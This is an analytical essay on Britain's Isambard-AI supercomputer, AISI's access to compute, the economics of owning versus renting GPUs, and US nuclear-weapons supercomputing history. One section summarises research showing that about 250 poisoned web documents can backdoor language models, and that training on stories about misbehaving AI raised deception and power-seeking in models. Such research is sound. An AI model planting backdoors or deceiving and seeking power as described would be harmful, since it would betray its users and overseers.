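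The government attaches firmer conditions when the law requires them. Under subsidy rules, free compute may cover no more than 70% of the cost of a small company's industrial research project, and the company has to fund the rest. The government could similarly require anyone who trains a large model on the machine to let AISI test it before release. The published criteria contain no such requirement, so the government appears not to have used this bargaining power.

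### A million hours for a start-up

The Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million of public money and works like a venture capital firm. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names the first seven companies the fund chose. Callosum received an investment, and the other six received computing time. Those six include Prima Mente, which builds AI models for research on brain disease, Cosine, which makes a coding assistant, and Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes.

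One million GPU-hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for more than a week. If each of the six companies used its full allowance within a year, they would take up about an eighth of the machine's capacity for that year. Fifteen more companies using the same amount would bring the total to 44%.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on a review of AIRR that the consultants London Economics carried out for the government. London Economics found that the two machines had enough capacity for their users in the initial phase, but that demand was starting to approach the limit, particularly because of Sovereign AI. Any hours AISI needs will have to come from the same capacity.

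### One year of use

The University of Bristol counted around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year, and said in *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* that every call had drawn more requests than it could satisfy. By December 2026 the machine was running at over 90% of capacity, according to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026), a newspaper column that is also the source of the split between academics and companies. In a May 2026 survey, 87% of users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. They had an interest in keeping access free, but the high rate of use suggests that the demand is real.

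The university has described ten projects in some detail and given the computing time for several of them. A team at University College London has used more than half a million GPU-hours to build language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. A Bristol group that trains AI to understand people's movements from video, partly to help people with dementia, has used 180,000 GPU-hours. A project on financial forecasts used 50,000. Researchers in Manchester adapted an air pollution model in two days on eight chips, which comes to 384 GPU-hours. Another project uses cameras to monitor a herd of 200 dairy cows for early signs of illness.

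Two of the ten projects in the publicity article concern AI safety, and AISI took part in both. The university gives no GPU-hours for either, so the count does not show that safety work used a fifth of the machine. The split in Olson's column does not show how much AISI has used either. Its shares of three quarters and a quarter leave none for a government institute, but both are approximate. One per cent of the machine is 480,000 GPU-hours a year, so AISI could have used a million hours without changing the rounded shares. Some of its work may also count as academic, since it often works with universities and research institutes.

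### What the safety projects found

One of the two was a study of data poisoning by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Language models learn from trillions of words, many from the open web, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to plant text that gives a future model a hidden flaw, or backdoor. The team tested models of a wide range of sizes and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to install a working backdoor, almost regardless of the model's size. Researchers had generally assumed that bigger models would take proportionally more, because they learn from more text.

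The other came from Geodesic Research, working with AISI. The group tested whether training a model on stories about dangerous AI makes it behave like the AI in those stories. It wrote synthetic news, research articles and fiction in which AI behaved well or badly, then trained language models from scratch on data that included this material. Models trained on material about badly behaved AI showed more deception and power-seeking, and those trained on material about well-behaved AI showed less. The positive material had a strong effect even when it made up 0.1% of the data.

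The researchers had to control the models' training data from the start, so they could not have run either experiment through a developer's public service. Isambard-AI gave the state the capacity to do this research, but the state could have obtained the same results by renting chips, or by letting Anthropic provide them for the poisoning study. Anthropic would then have controlled the hardware for research into a weakness of its own products.

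The work has also had some influence on developers. The University of Bristol reports that OpenAI has used Geodesic's synthetic data in its own experiments. This leverage is modest, and OpenAI chose to use the data because the findings were useful. Still, companies cannot withdraw published results the way they can withdraw the access AISI has depended on to test closed models.

### Drift, or a broad purpose from the start?

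Isambard-AI has arguably drifted from its mission. Ministers announced the money at a safety summit and said it would help researchers make advanced AI safe. The grant agreement puts "research that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" ahead of any other use. When the science department drafted its access rules in spring 2024, it named AI safety as a research field and had not yet decided what to offer start-ups. Two years later, start-ups could each have a million GPU-hours, and AI safety was not among the priority fields.

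But the founding documents were also broad. The same sentence of the grant agreement also covers universities, non-profit research organisations, the wider academic community and public bodies. The summit press release promised progress in drug discovery and clean energy, and assigned Dawn to fusion, healthcare and climate modelling. The review behind the programme was about a shortage of computers for research. Anyone who read these documents in 2023 could have expected biologists and vets to use the machine.

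So "drift" is too strong. The machine is doing what its terms allowed, though safety has moved down from first place on the list. The UK government's June 2026 description of the programme, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, justifies it by citing the shortage of public compute, faster AI innovation and the growth agenda. The charge would be more serious if AISI had asked for time on the machine and failed to get it, but there is no evidence of this. AISI tests closed models on the developers' chips, so it may not have needed much time on Isambard-AI.

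Supporters of Isambard-AI now talk more about sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to keep using AI when foreign governments or companies object. Hazell (2026), of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, makes this case in *UK Sovereign AI*. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Hazell takes this as proof that a country which rents its AI from abroad can lose access to it through decisions made by others.

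Isambard-AI could not have kept either model running, because Anthropic holds the weights. As written, the American order also covered British government testers, and owning a supercomputer would not have helped them. The machine can be used to train a substitute. Cosine is using it to train a coding model that British banks and defence companies could run on their own servers. Olson expects the model early in 2027. It might protect those companies from a decision made abroad, but the government would learn nothing new from it about what Anthropic or OpenAI is building.

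### The £1.5 billion claim

AISI says on its website that it has priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute, in AIRR and the "exascale supercomputing programme". An exascale computer can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, around four times Isambard-AI's speed on the precise arithmetic that scientists use for simulations.

The £1.5 billion compute figure is several years old. GrantForward, a research funding database, still carries a description of AISI from when it had a little over 30 technical staff, and that description gives the same figure. AISI has since updated its staff numbers and budget but not the compute figure, even though the plans behind it collapsed and were later revived in a different form.

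In 2023 the Conservative government planned to spend £300 million on AIRR's first machines, £500 million on expanding the programme, and £800 million on an exascale computer in Edinburgh. These plans total £1.6 billion, which is probably where AISI's figure of £1.5 billion comes from. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the £500 million and the £800 million, saying its predecessor had announced them without setting the money aside. The two parties have argued about this ever since. UKRI told researchers in September 2024 that the exascale project was "paused, not cancelled". For most of the following year, only about £300 million of the planned hardware remained, most of it in a Bristol machine that had not fully opened.

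Labour revived the Edinburgh project in 2025, with £750 million for a successor to ARCHER2, the national supercomputer there. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run it, was still choosing a supplier in autumn 2026 and expected the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028. The government has also promised another £750 million for an AI supercomputer in 2030. These two machines bring the total back above £1.5 billion, so AISI's claim is correct if planned machines are included. The public AI machines operating in late 2026 cost less than a quarter of £1.5 billion.

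Even a correct total would be little help in judging AISI's position, because it is the price of machines that thousands of people share. AISI's share could be half of the hours or a hundredth. It is also unclear what priority for a safety institute would mean in Edinburgh, where scientists from every field will be waiting for computing time.

### Owned and rented capacity

In 2025 the government committed to expanding AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but it does not intend to own all of the new capacity. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a procurement notice from the science department, describes a "blended portfolio" of public machines and cloud services. The department wants a single company to act as broker, signing contracts with several cloud providers, connecting their chips to the website where researchers already apply for AIRR time, and reporting on usage. It published the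 first notice in September 2025 and was still consulting potential suppliers in the latest, from February 2026.

Part of the reason is the demand the government expects. Salmon describes a second report for the government, in which the consultancy Technopolis estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and predicts 1.1 trillion by 2031. If these figures are for Britain, they look far too high. Supplying 33 billion hours a year would take almost four million H100s running day and night, more than twice what OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours is about a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. A rise in demand is believable, but these figures are a poor basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

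In the meantime, the UK government ran a small trial of renting compute. Its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with approved cloud providers. The call was open for a week in July 2026 and aimed to pick about 20 projects, so the scheme would cost at most £8 million. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre in the north of England, hands out the credits and lends engineers to projects that need help. Assessors score each project on its benefit to the country, its likely impact, the difference public support would make, and the team's ability to deliver. Safety is considered only under the last criterion, where applicants must show that they can carry out the project safely.

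On Isambard-AI, the government can pause other people's jobs to give AISI priority. If it rented chips instead, it could withdraw credits from the companies it supports, but the provider would still decide how soon the chips were free and who got them next. But a broker with contracts at several cloud companies might find AISI a few thousand chips in an emergency without interrupting other users' research. For short bursts of work that need no special secrecy, a good contract may serve a safety institute better than a crowded public machine.

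In June 2026 Cambridge opened Zenith, a £36 million replacement for Dawn with about six times its performance. The AI supercomputer planned for 2030 will combine several types of chip, and £400 million of its £750 million budget is for specialised ones. Part of that money is committed to buying new chips for running AI models, which the government hopes will help British designers, so the machine is already a tool of industrial policy. Isambard-AI's original grant ends in December 2029, with an option for one more year. If the option lapses or the new machine is as late as the last one, Britain's AI researchers, including AISI, could have much less public compute for some months than they have now.

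## What it costs to own a machine rather than rent one

Researchers use Isambard-AI for free, but every hour costs the state money, and the amount depends mainly on how busy the machine is. Owning it looks like good value if it stays busy and useful for about five years. Ownership looks worse for an institute that wants its own chips for only a few weeks after an important model comes out.

### The cost of a used hour

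An owner pays for a machine whether or not anyone uses it, so the price has to be spread over the hours of use:

cost per used GPU-hour = purchase price ÷ (chips × hours in a year × years of service × utilization) + power and staff per used GPU-hour

Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips, or about £41,300 per chip. Over five years of 8,760 hours each, the chips could provide 239 million GPU-hours, so the purchase alone costs £0.94 per GPU-hour if they are always in use. At 80% utilization, meaning the machine is doing work for 80% of the available hours, that rises to £1.18, and at 40% it is £2.36.

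The £0.94 is based on an assumed five years of service. The original grant covers less than four and a half years of full service, and a life that short would raise the figure to £1.07. A sixth year, which some American government supercomputers have reached, would lower it to £0.79. The government also has to pay for the machine at the start, and if it borrows the money at 4% a year, interest adds about £0.12.

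The estimates for power and staff are rougher. The site has a 5-megawatt supply, or a little over 900 watts per chip, which comes to 23p per chip per hour at an assumed 25p per kilowatt-hour. Liquid cooling adds only 6% to the computer's own electricity use, according to the University of Bristol, whereas air cooling has traditionally added 90–100% for supercomputers. Air cooling would raise the 23p to more than 40p. Fifty staff at £70,000 each would add 7p.

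Running costs of 30p would bring the total to £1.24 per hour at full use, £1.55 at 80% and £3.11 at 40%. The last figure is a little too high, since idle chips draw less power. All three are too high if the £225 million already covers some of the running costs.

### What the same hour costs to rent

The closest match on the rental market to the chips in Isambard-AI is Nvidia's H100, which belongs to the same generation. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists a price of $5.97 per chip-hour for Amazon's Capacity Blocks, which customers reserve and pay for in advance.

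Customers who want chips on demand, with no commitment, usually pay the big cloud companies more. Another IntuitionLabs price comparison gives 2026 prices for a server with eight H100s, which work out at $6.88 per chip-hour from Amazon, $11.06 from Google and $12.29 from Microsoft. Smaller specialists charge much less, for example $3.99 at Lambda and $3.29 at RunPod. These list prices are only a rough guide, because large customers negotiate and IntuitionLabs' other comparison puts Microsoft at $6.98.

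Owning costs the same as renting on demand when utilization equals the owner's cost per available hour divided by the rental price. Compared with a Capacity Block, for instance, break-even utilization is £1.24 divided by £4.48, or 28%. The table assumes $1.33 to the pound.

| H100 rental | Price per chip-hour | Break-even utilization, purchase price only | Break-even utilization with power and staff |
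|---|---|---|---|
| RunPod, on demand | $3.29 (£2.47) | 38% | 50% |
| Lambda, on demand | $3.99 (£2.99) | 32% | 42% |
| Amazon, Capacity Block | $5.97 (£4.48) | 21% | 28% |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 (£5.16) | 18% | 24% |
| Microsoft, on demand | $12.29 (£9.22) | 10% | 13% |

At the 90% utilization reported for Isambard-AI, each hour of use costs about £1.38 per chip, which is well below every price in the table. However, the realistic alternative to owning 5,448 chips for five years is a long contract, which is cheaper than renting by the hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bases these figures on a survey of more than 100 providers and customers. It has a stake in this market because it sells price data and helps to arrange rentals, but its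 figures reflect what customers pay better than list prices do.

A renter with a one-year contract pays for idle hours too, so low utilization hurts renter and owner alike. The choice then depends on how many years the government will need the machine. At the March 2026 price, 5,448 chips would cost £84 million a year to rent, compared with about £14 million to run the same number of owned chips. The difference of £70 million a year would repay the purchase price in 3.2 years. At the October 2025 price, repayment would take 4.8 years, almost the whole life of the machine. Rental prices rose enough in those five months to turn a roughly even choice into a clear gain for the owner, and they could fall as quickly. A discount for a large order or a five-year term would also make renting cheaper.

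### How busy public machines are

The most detailed recent figures for a British national machine come from ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, which scientists use mostly for simulations. ARCHER2's *Monthly Reporting* (2026) shows that jobs took up 91.3% of the available capacity from April to June 2026, but the service charged only 75.6% to projects' allocations. The rest ran without charge, for instance in a low-priority queue that fills gaps between other jobs.

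The right figure of the two to use in the cost formula depends on what the free work is worth. That work may be good science, but some users might not have run it if it had used up their allocation. With Isambard-AI's costs, a machine that was 91.3% busy would cost £1.36 per used hour, or £1.64 if only the charged hours count. Both are below the on-demand prices.

How much computing time a project is allocated is a poor guide to how much it uses. ARCHER2 had 97.5% of its capacity allocated for the quarter, but one project with about 64,000 node-hours ran no jobs, while others used far more than their share. A safety institute with a guaranteed allocation could also leave much of it idle, and the operators would have to give those hours to other users to keep the cost down.

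High utilization makes each hour of computing cheaper, but it also makes users wait longer, which utilization figures don't show. Waiting times rise steeply as a machine fills up. In the simplest model of a queue, where jobs arrive at random and run one at a time, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is utilization. The wait equals one job length at 50% utilization, four at 80% and nine at 90%. Real supercomputers run many jobs at once and have shorter waits, but the curve has a similar shape. On ARCHER2, jobs that ran for 17 to 32 hours used 42% of the capacity. Someone who needed a large part of such a machine in an emergency might have to wait a day or more for enough of these jobs to finish, unless the operators stopped them.

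The figures also don't measure how well a job uses its chips. A program that has frozen or spends most of its time waiting for data still counts as use until it ends. Even well-run training falls far short of a chip's theoretical speed. Pilz and colleagues assume it reaches 40%. Programs waste time on rented chips too, but the renter pays for it. A company given a million free GPU-hours on Isambard-AI has less reason to fix a slow program, although those hours cost the state around £1.4 million.

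### Falling behind on cost

A chip does the same work per hour in its fifth year as in its first, but it becomes obsolete because newer chips do that work for less money. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If this continued for five years, the same money would buy about seven times as much performance.

Newer machines also need less electricity for the same work. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, or 4.3 over five years. Together, these trends suggest that by Isambard-AI's fifth birthday, buying and running a new machine would be cheaper than continuing to power the old one. Isambard-AI would still use 23p of electricity per chip-hour, while a new machine could do the same work for about 18p, made up of 13p in purchase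 cost and 5p in electricity.

This calculation assumes that machines get cheaper in line with the trend, but in 2026 the rental market moved in the opposite direction. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed up until 2028. It also reports that many observers had expected H100 rents to fall sharply once Nvidia's next generation arrived, and that financial analysts had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years. Old chips keep their value in a shortage because buyers can't get the better ones.

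For a safety institute, the rising cost of using old chips relative to new ones matters most in work that takes many GPU-hours, such as running agent tests for days or fine-tuning the same model hundreds of times. Training small models from scratch, as Geodesic Research did to study the effect of stories about dangerous AI, also takes many GPU-hours. An institute with old chips can still do this work, but it gets fewer results for its money than one with new chips. The gap widens if developers adopt number formats that old chips do not support. Between 2019 and 2025, AI training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which need less memory and calculation.

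### Falling behind in rank

A public machine also falls behind the largest ones, even if it remains cheap to run. Pilz and colleagues fitted a growth trend to 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a machine that matches the leader today will have about a hundredth of the new leader's performance in five years.

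Growth may have sped up since then. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for five years, today's leader would have less than 0.3% of the top machine's capacity. Two years of records are weak evidence for a five-year forecast, and electricity supply may slow growth. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. But even if capacity doubled only once a year, today's leader would have 3% of the top machine's capacity after five years.

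Isambard-AI, in Bristol, was much smaller than the largest known site from the start, and it has since fallen further behind. In June 2025, shortly before regular users got access to the full machine, the largest known site had the capacity of 300,000 H100s. Isambard-AI had 1.8% of that, counting each of its chips as one H100. By November 2026 the largest known site had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Isambard-AI had less than 0.4% of that.

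New chips alone would not preserve a machine's rank. About half of the 2.5-fold yearly growth in performance comes from better chips and half from using more of them, each contributing a factor of 1.6. A government that replaced all its chips with the latest model every year, but never added any, would still fall to about a tenth of the leader's performance in five years. To keep up, it would have to nearly double its hardware spending every year, because the cost of the leading machines grew 1.9-fold annually. Governments have not done this, and the performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' machines. If the public sector kept upgrading at that pace, its performance relative to companies' would fall almost six-fold in five years.

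A machine's rank hardly matters for running an open-weight model. Even a model ten times the size of Kimi K3 would need only about 280 of Isambard-AI's chips, or 5% of the machine. Rank also matters little for testing a closed model on the developer's chips.

It matters a great deal for experiments on how frontier models learn. Training a model on 50,000 chips for three months would take 108 million GPU-hours, more than two years of Isambard-AI's entire capacity. A public institute could not realistically repeat that training with different data to see whether a dangerous behaviour disappears. Checking whether the data-poisoning study's results hold for frontier-size models would also take a frontier developer's computers.

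Pilz and colleagues report that the largest company machines have consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, but that those needs have grown 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, even if a government bought the world's leading machine, it could carry out the largest kind of training run for only a little under two years. After that, it could still run smaller experiments, but it would have to argue that their results apply to bigger models.

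### Protection against shortages

The best argument for owning chips is that the owner still has them when nobody will rent or sell more. The market came close to that in early 2026. AI servers need a lot of memory, and SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of memory. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres, while demand from AI agents was growing quickly.

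SemiAnalysis found that by March, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip it tracked. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s (a version with more memory), half the providers it asked had none left. That is a small order for an AI company, but about the size a safety institute might place. The weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill 70 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the model had come out that month, an institute without its own chips or a contract might have been unable to run it on hardware it controlled.

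Prices kept rising later in the year. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Nvidia benefits if customers believe that its old chips hold their value, but the increase she described fits the other evidence. Wang and Tan (2026), in *直击英伟达财报电话会*, a Chinese article on the company's earnings call, also quote Kress as saying that the price of AI models' output had fallen by almost 60% since May.

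Falling token prices give an institute another way to cope with a chip shortage. If it only wants to test what an open-weight model can do, it can pay a company that already hosts the model. It still needs chips to fine-tune the model, study its internals or keep the test secret.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply towards the end of 2026. If the oversupply lasts, a government that bought chips when prices were highest will have overpaid, while one that rented can sign a cheaper contract.

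Owning a machine protects the state from rising prices only while the machine lasts. Britain did well to buy Isambard-AI before memory prices soared, but it will have to buy a replacement at the market price. A long rental contract signed before the shortage would have given much the same protection until it expired. Either approach works only if the government commits early, before it knows it will need the chips.

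A financial contract could protect a renter only against rising prices. In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs large derivatives markets, announced futures on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips. If those prices rose, a public agency that had bought the futures could use the profit to cover its higher cloud bill. Campbell reports in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the planned October launch fell through because the American regulator had not approved the contracts in time. Even with futures, the agency might find no chips to rent in a shortage.

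### Testing in bursts

An institute that tests models may need many chips for the two weeks after an important release and few for the following month. Tests of closed models run on the developers' chips, so these bursts of demand come mostly from testing open-weight models.

Suppose an institute wants 200 chips for two weeks after each of six releases a year. Renting them through Capacity Blocks would cost £1.8 million for about 403,000 GPU-hours. Owning 200 chips at Isambard-AI's costs would come to £2.2 million a year, and they would be in use only 23% of the time. Renting is slightly cheaper, and the gap would probably be wider in practice because a small buyer would pay more per chip than Isambard-AI did. Owning breaks even at 28% use, or about 100 days a year.

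But a tester's busiest weeks may also be the most expensive ones. The rental price of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 per hour in six weeks in spring 2026, and the investor Tunguz argues that demand jumps when developers release major models. The evidence for this is weak, because major releases are so frequent that almost any price jump will fall near one, and the general shortage was getting worse over the same weeks. If Tunguz is right, though, doubled prices would bring the institute's bill to £3.6 million and make owning much cheaper than renting. AISI could still afford to rent at that price, but it would have a more serious problem if it couldn't find 200 chips at all.

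An institute saves money by owning each chip it would keep busy for more than about 28% of the year and renting the rest. Fine-tuning experiments and studies of a model's internal workings raise the number worth owning, because they can wait until the urgent tests are over and run between releases on chips that would otherwise be idle.

A large shared machine would be cheaper, if the institute can really go to the front of the queue. The 200 chips are less than 4% of Isambard-AI, and other researchers would keep them busy between bursts. At £1.24 an hour, the institute's 403,000 hours would cost the state about £500,000 a year, less than a third of the price of Capacity Blocks, though other users would have to wait. A machine that only the institute used would stand idle for much of the year. Isambard-AI would be affordable as a reserve for safety testing because the institute would share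 it with the biologists and start-ups that seem to have pulled it away from safety.

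## Supercomputers for the US nuclear weapons programme

The American nuclear weapons laboratories use supercomputers more steadily than an institute that tests AI models in bursts would. Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the laboratories have relied heavily on simulations to judge whether the weapons in the stockpile would still work, and they run these on supercomputers in their own buildings. The programme is probably the best historical argument for a state owning its supercomputers, but the state also owned the weapons, the test data and the software.

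### Replacing explosions with calculations

Three government laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, design American nuclear weapons and vouch for them. For 47 years they relied mainly on test explosions, more than 1,000 in all. The last took place in September 1992, and President George H. W. Bush began a moratorium the next month. According to *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), the Energy Department responded by starting the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995 to build, within ten years, computers and software good enough to do much of what the tests had done. Larzelere once directed the office that ran ASCI, and Livermore commissioned the history, so its verdicts are generous.

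To assess a weapon by simulation, scientists write a program, called a code, with equations for how the weapon's explosives, metals and nuclear fuel behave. The code divides the weapon into many small cells and calculates what happens in each from one instant to the next. The scientists run it on a design the country once tested and compare the result with measurements from the real explosion. If the two agree well enough, the scientists change the inputs to describe the weapon as it is now, perhaps with an aged part or a newly made replacement, and run the code again. Laboratory experiments help them check the physics. Each year the three laboratory directors tell the president whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, as federal law now requires.

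The codes of the early 1990s could not do this well. They mostly worked in one or two dimensions, and they contained adjustments that scientists had fitted to past test results. Those adjustments became less trustworthy as the weapons aged and their parts changed. ASCI's codes had to work in three dimensions and calculate from physics much of what the old codes had based on test results.

In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, worked out how fast a computer the weapons programme would need. They started with the crucial moment when fusion fuel boosts the explosion in a weapon's first stage. A good two-dimensional simulation of it took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time. Simulating it in three dimensions would multiply the work by 1,000, and better physics would multiply it by another 100, for a total of 50 million hours. They wanted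 an answer within 100 hours, so that the analyst would still remember the question, which would require the power of 500,000 Crays. Each Cray could do 333 million calculations a second, so the new machine would need to do about 167 trillion, or 167 teraflops.

ASCI set its target at 100 teraflops, more than 7,000 times the speed of Livermore's best computer. On a much slower machine, the simulation's cells would be too coarse for scientists to tell whether a strange result came from the approximation or from real physics they had not known about.

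ASCI had to move quickly because people had to check the new codes against the old tests, and the scientists who had run those tests would start to retire around 2005. Purple, a machine that IBM built for Livermore, reached the target that year. LLNL's *Purple supercomputer fades to black* calls it the first machine able to produce the three-dimensional simulations routinely. But McCoy, Clouse and Neely, who later ran Livermore's weapons computing, describe the 2005 simulations as entry-level in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*. They date routine use at a resolution good enough for design and assessment to around 2020, 25 years after the programme began.

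McCoy and colleagues add that sceptics once said the United States would never field a modified weapon without a confirming test, and that most of them have stopped saying so. This shows that the government trusts the simulations, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because nobody has compared their predictions with a new full-scale explosion.

### What the laboratories gained by having their own machines

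Weapon designs and test records are secret, so the computers that process them have to be on a guarded site. In 1995 the links between the laboratories were not secure enough for scientists at one to work productively on a classified machine at another. This was one reason ASCI ordered two large machines in 1996, one for Los Alamos and one for Livermore, although its budget covered only one.

The laboratories also knew they would be simulating the same few weapon types for decades, whereas a cloud contract suits a customer who may want to leave. Teams of 20 to 30 people wrote and maintained each major code, which could be used on several successive computers. The codes had to be rewritten when the design of the machines changed, so the laboratories had good reason to want a say in that design.

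ASCI spent over $5.2 billion in its first decade, more than 80% of it on staff and only about 15% on machines. A government that only bought similar machines would therefore be copying the smaller part of the programme. The machine spending comes to roughly $780 million for the eleven large computers Larzelere lists, or about $70 million each.

Legal ownership mattered less than having the machine on site and under the laboratory's control. Livermore has bought large computers on lease-to-own contracts for two decades, paying over several years. It bought El Capitan, its current $600 million machine, the same way. A long lease on an on-site computer protects secrets as well as a purchase does, and an AI institute could ask for the same terms.

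Control also let the government redirect a machine quickly. When the Omicron variant of the coronavirus made the available antibody treatments ineffective in December 2021, a government sponsor asked Livermore to redesign one of them. The laboratory gave the project a large part of Sierra, then its biggest computer, and had a complete design in less than three weeks. Experiments later showed that the best versions worked against the variant. The British government has reserved a similar right to redirect Isambard-AI.

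This doesn't prove that buying was always the best choice. Defense Daily's *GAO Urges Better Vetting For NNSA’s High-Performance Computer Purchases* covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had "a predetermined solution" before it ordered El Capitan. They wanted a fuller analysis of the alternatives in future, checked by an independent body. McCoy and colleagues say that cloud computing would be far too expensive at Livermore's scale. That is plausible for machines that are busy all year, but the claim comes from the people who bought them and who have a reason to defend the purchase.

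### Machines that retired in working order

The laboratories usually retire a supercomputer because a better one is available, and seldom because it has broken down. ASCI Red, the programme's first machine, had more than 9,000 processors, and its designers feared that one would fail about every 27 hours. It averaged several hundred hours between hardware failures, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. Sandia switched it off after nine years, while it was still reliable, because a newer computer could make better use of its space, power and cooling.

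Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, was the first computer to sustain 1,000 teraflops. It cost $121 million and was still among the world's 25 fastest when it closed after less than five years, according to Physics Today's *World's first petaflop-capable supercomputer is retired* (2013). Sequoia, at Livermore, ranked 12th when the laboratory shut it down, according to HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned Making Room for El Capitan* (2020). SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* reports that Sierra was retired because nobody made its chips any more and support for its software had ended. Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, told Livermore's users to move their data off the attached storage within three weeks.

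| Machine | Laboratory | Start of service | Years in service | Main reason for retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1997 | About 9 | Newer machines did more for the same space and power |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | Under 5 | The Energy Department had a faster machine |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | Almost 8 | Livermore wanted the floor space for El Capitan |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | About 7 | Parts and software support had run out, and El Capitan was about 19 times faster |
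| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | Still running | |

Most of these machines lasted longer than the five years assumed in the cost estimate for Isambard-AI. If El Capitan runs for seven years, as Sierra did, its purchase price comes to about $86 million a year, excluding electricity and staff.

Roadrunner's short life shows the risk of an unusual design. Its 12,000 main chips were modified versions of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The weapons codes have been in use for decades, so a laboratory that adapts them to an unusual chip may have to adapt them again a few years later.

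Replacing a machine takes planning as well as money. Livermore shut down Sequoia in January 2020 to make room for its successor, El Capitan, which HPCwire expected in 2022 but which arrived in 2024. Sierra could run the work in the meantime. Livermore also spent nearly $100 million on extra power and cooling so it could run two of the largest machines at once. The old machine has to keep running for about 18 months while staff install and test the new one.

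The weapons programme's permanent task did not guarantee that El Capitan would be an exascale machine. In early 2018 the programme's five-year budget had no room for one. Energy Secretary Rick Perry heard about this, asked about it on a visit to Livermore that March, and told the laboratory to draw up a budget that would pay for an exascale machine. McCoy and colleagues think El Capitan would very likely have been less powerful if Perry had not raised the matter.

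### A customer that changed what companies built

In the early 1990s the federal government was the main buyer of the most powerful computers, and it was cutting back after the Cold War. Nine manufacturers came to an ASCI workshop in September 1994, and within a year four of them had gone bankrupt or left the business. The industry might not survive, and ASCI needed it to develop machines that did not yet exist.

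In January 1995, ASCI's director, Gil Weigand, decided to buy a one-teraflop computer for Sandia, before the programme had any official funding. The fastest machine in the world then managed 0.17 teraflops, and many computer scientists did not expect anyone to reach one teraflop before 2000. Companies had 30 days to submit proposals. Intel won a contract that obliged it to keep delivering hardware until the machine met its specification. The machine, ASCI Red, passed one teraflop in December 1996, proving that thousands of ordinary processors could work together on one problem. But the order did not secure a lasting supplier, because Intel left the supercomputer business within about a year to stop competing with the customers who bought its processors.

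For its next two machines, ASCI sought designs that companies could also sell to other customers. It set a few firm requirements and a longer list of targets, and let bidders trade one target against another. IBM and Silicon Graphics each built a machine by linking large numbers of their commercial computers. By November 1999 the weapons laboratories had the three fastest supercomputers in the world.

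The clearest case of a government order rescuing a company is Red Storm, which Cray built for Sandia National Laboratories. According to HPCwire (2012), Sandia's managers told Cray that the custom processors it was known for were the wrong approach for the future, and that it should build its machines from large numbers of processors working in parallel. Sandia's *From helping destroy an errant satellite to aiding a foundering computer company* reports that Cray's chief executive, Peter Ungaro, later said the project had saved the company. Ungaro was speaking at a party for the machine's retirement, so he may have been flattering Sandia. The sales are better evidence, as Red Storm had 124 descendants at 70 sites around the world.

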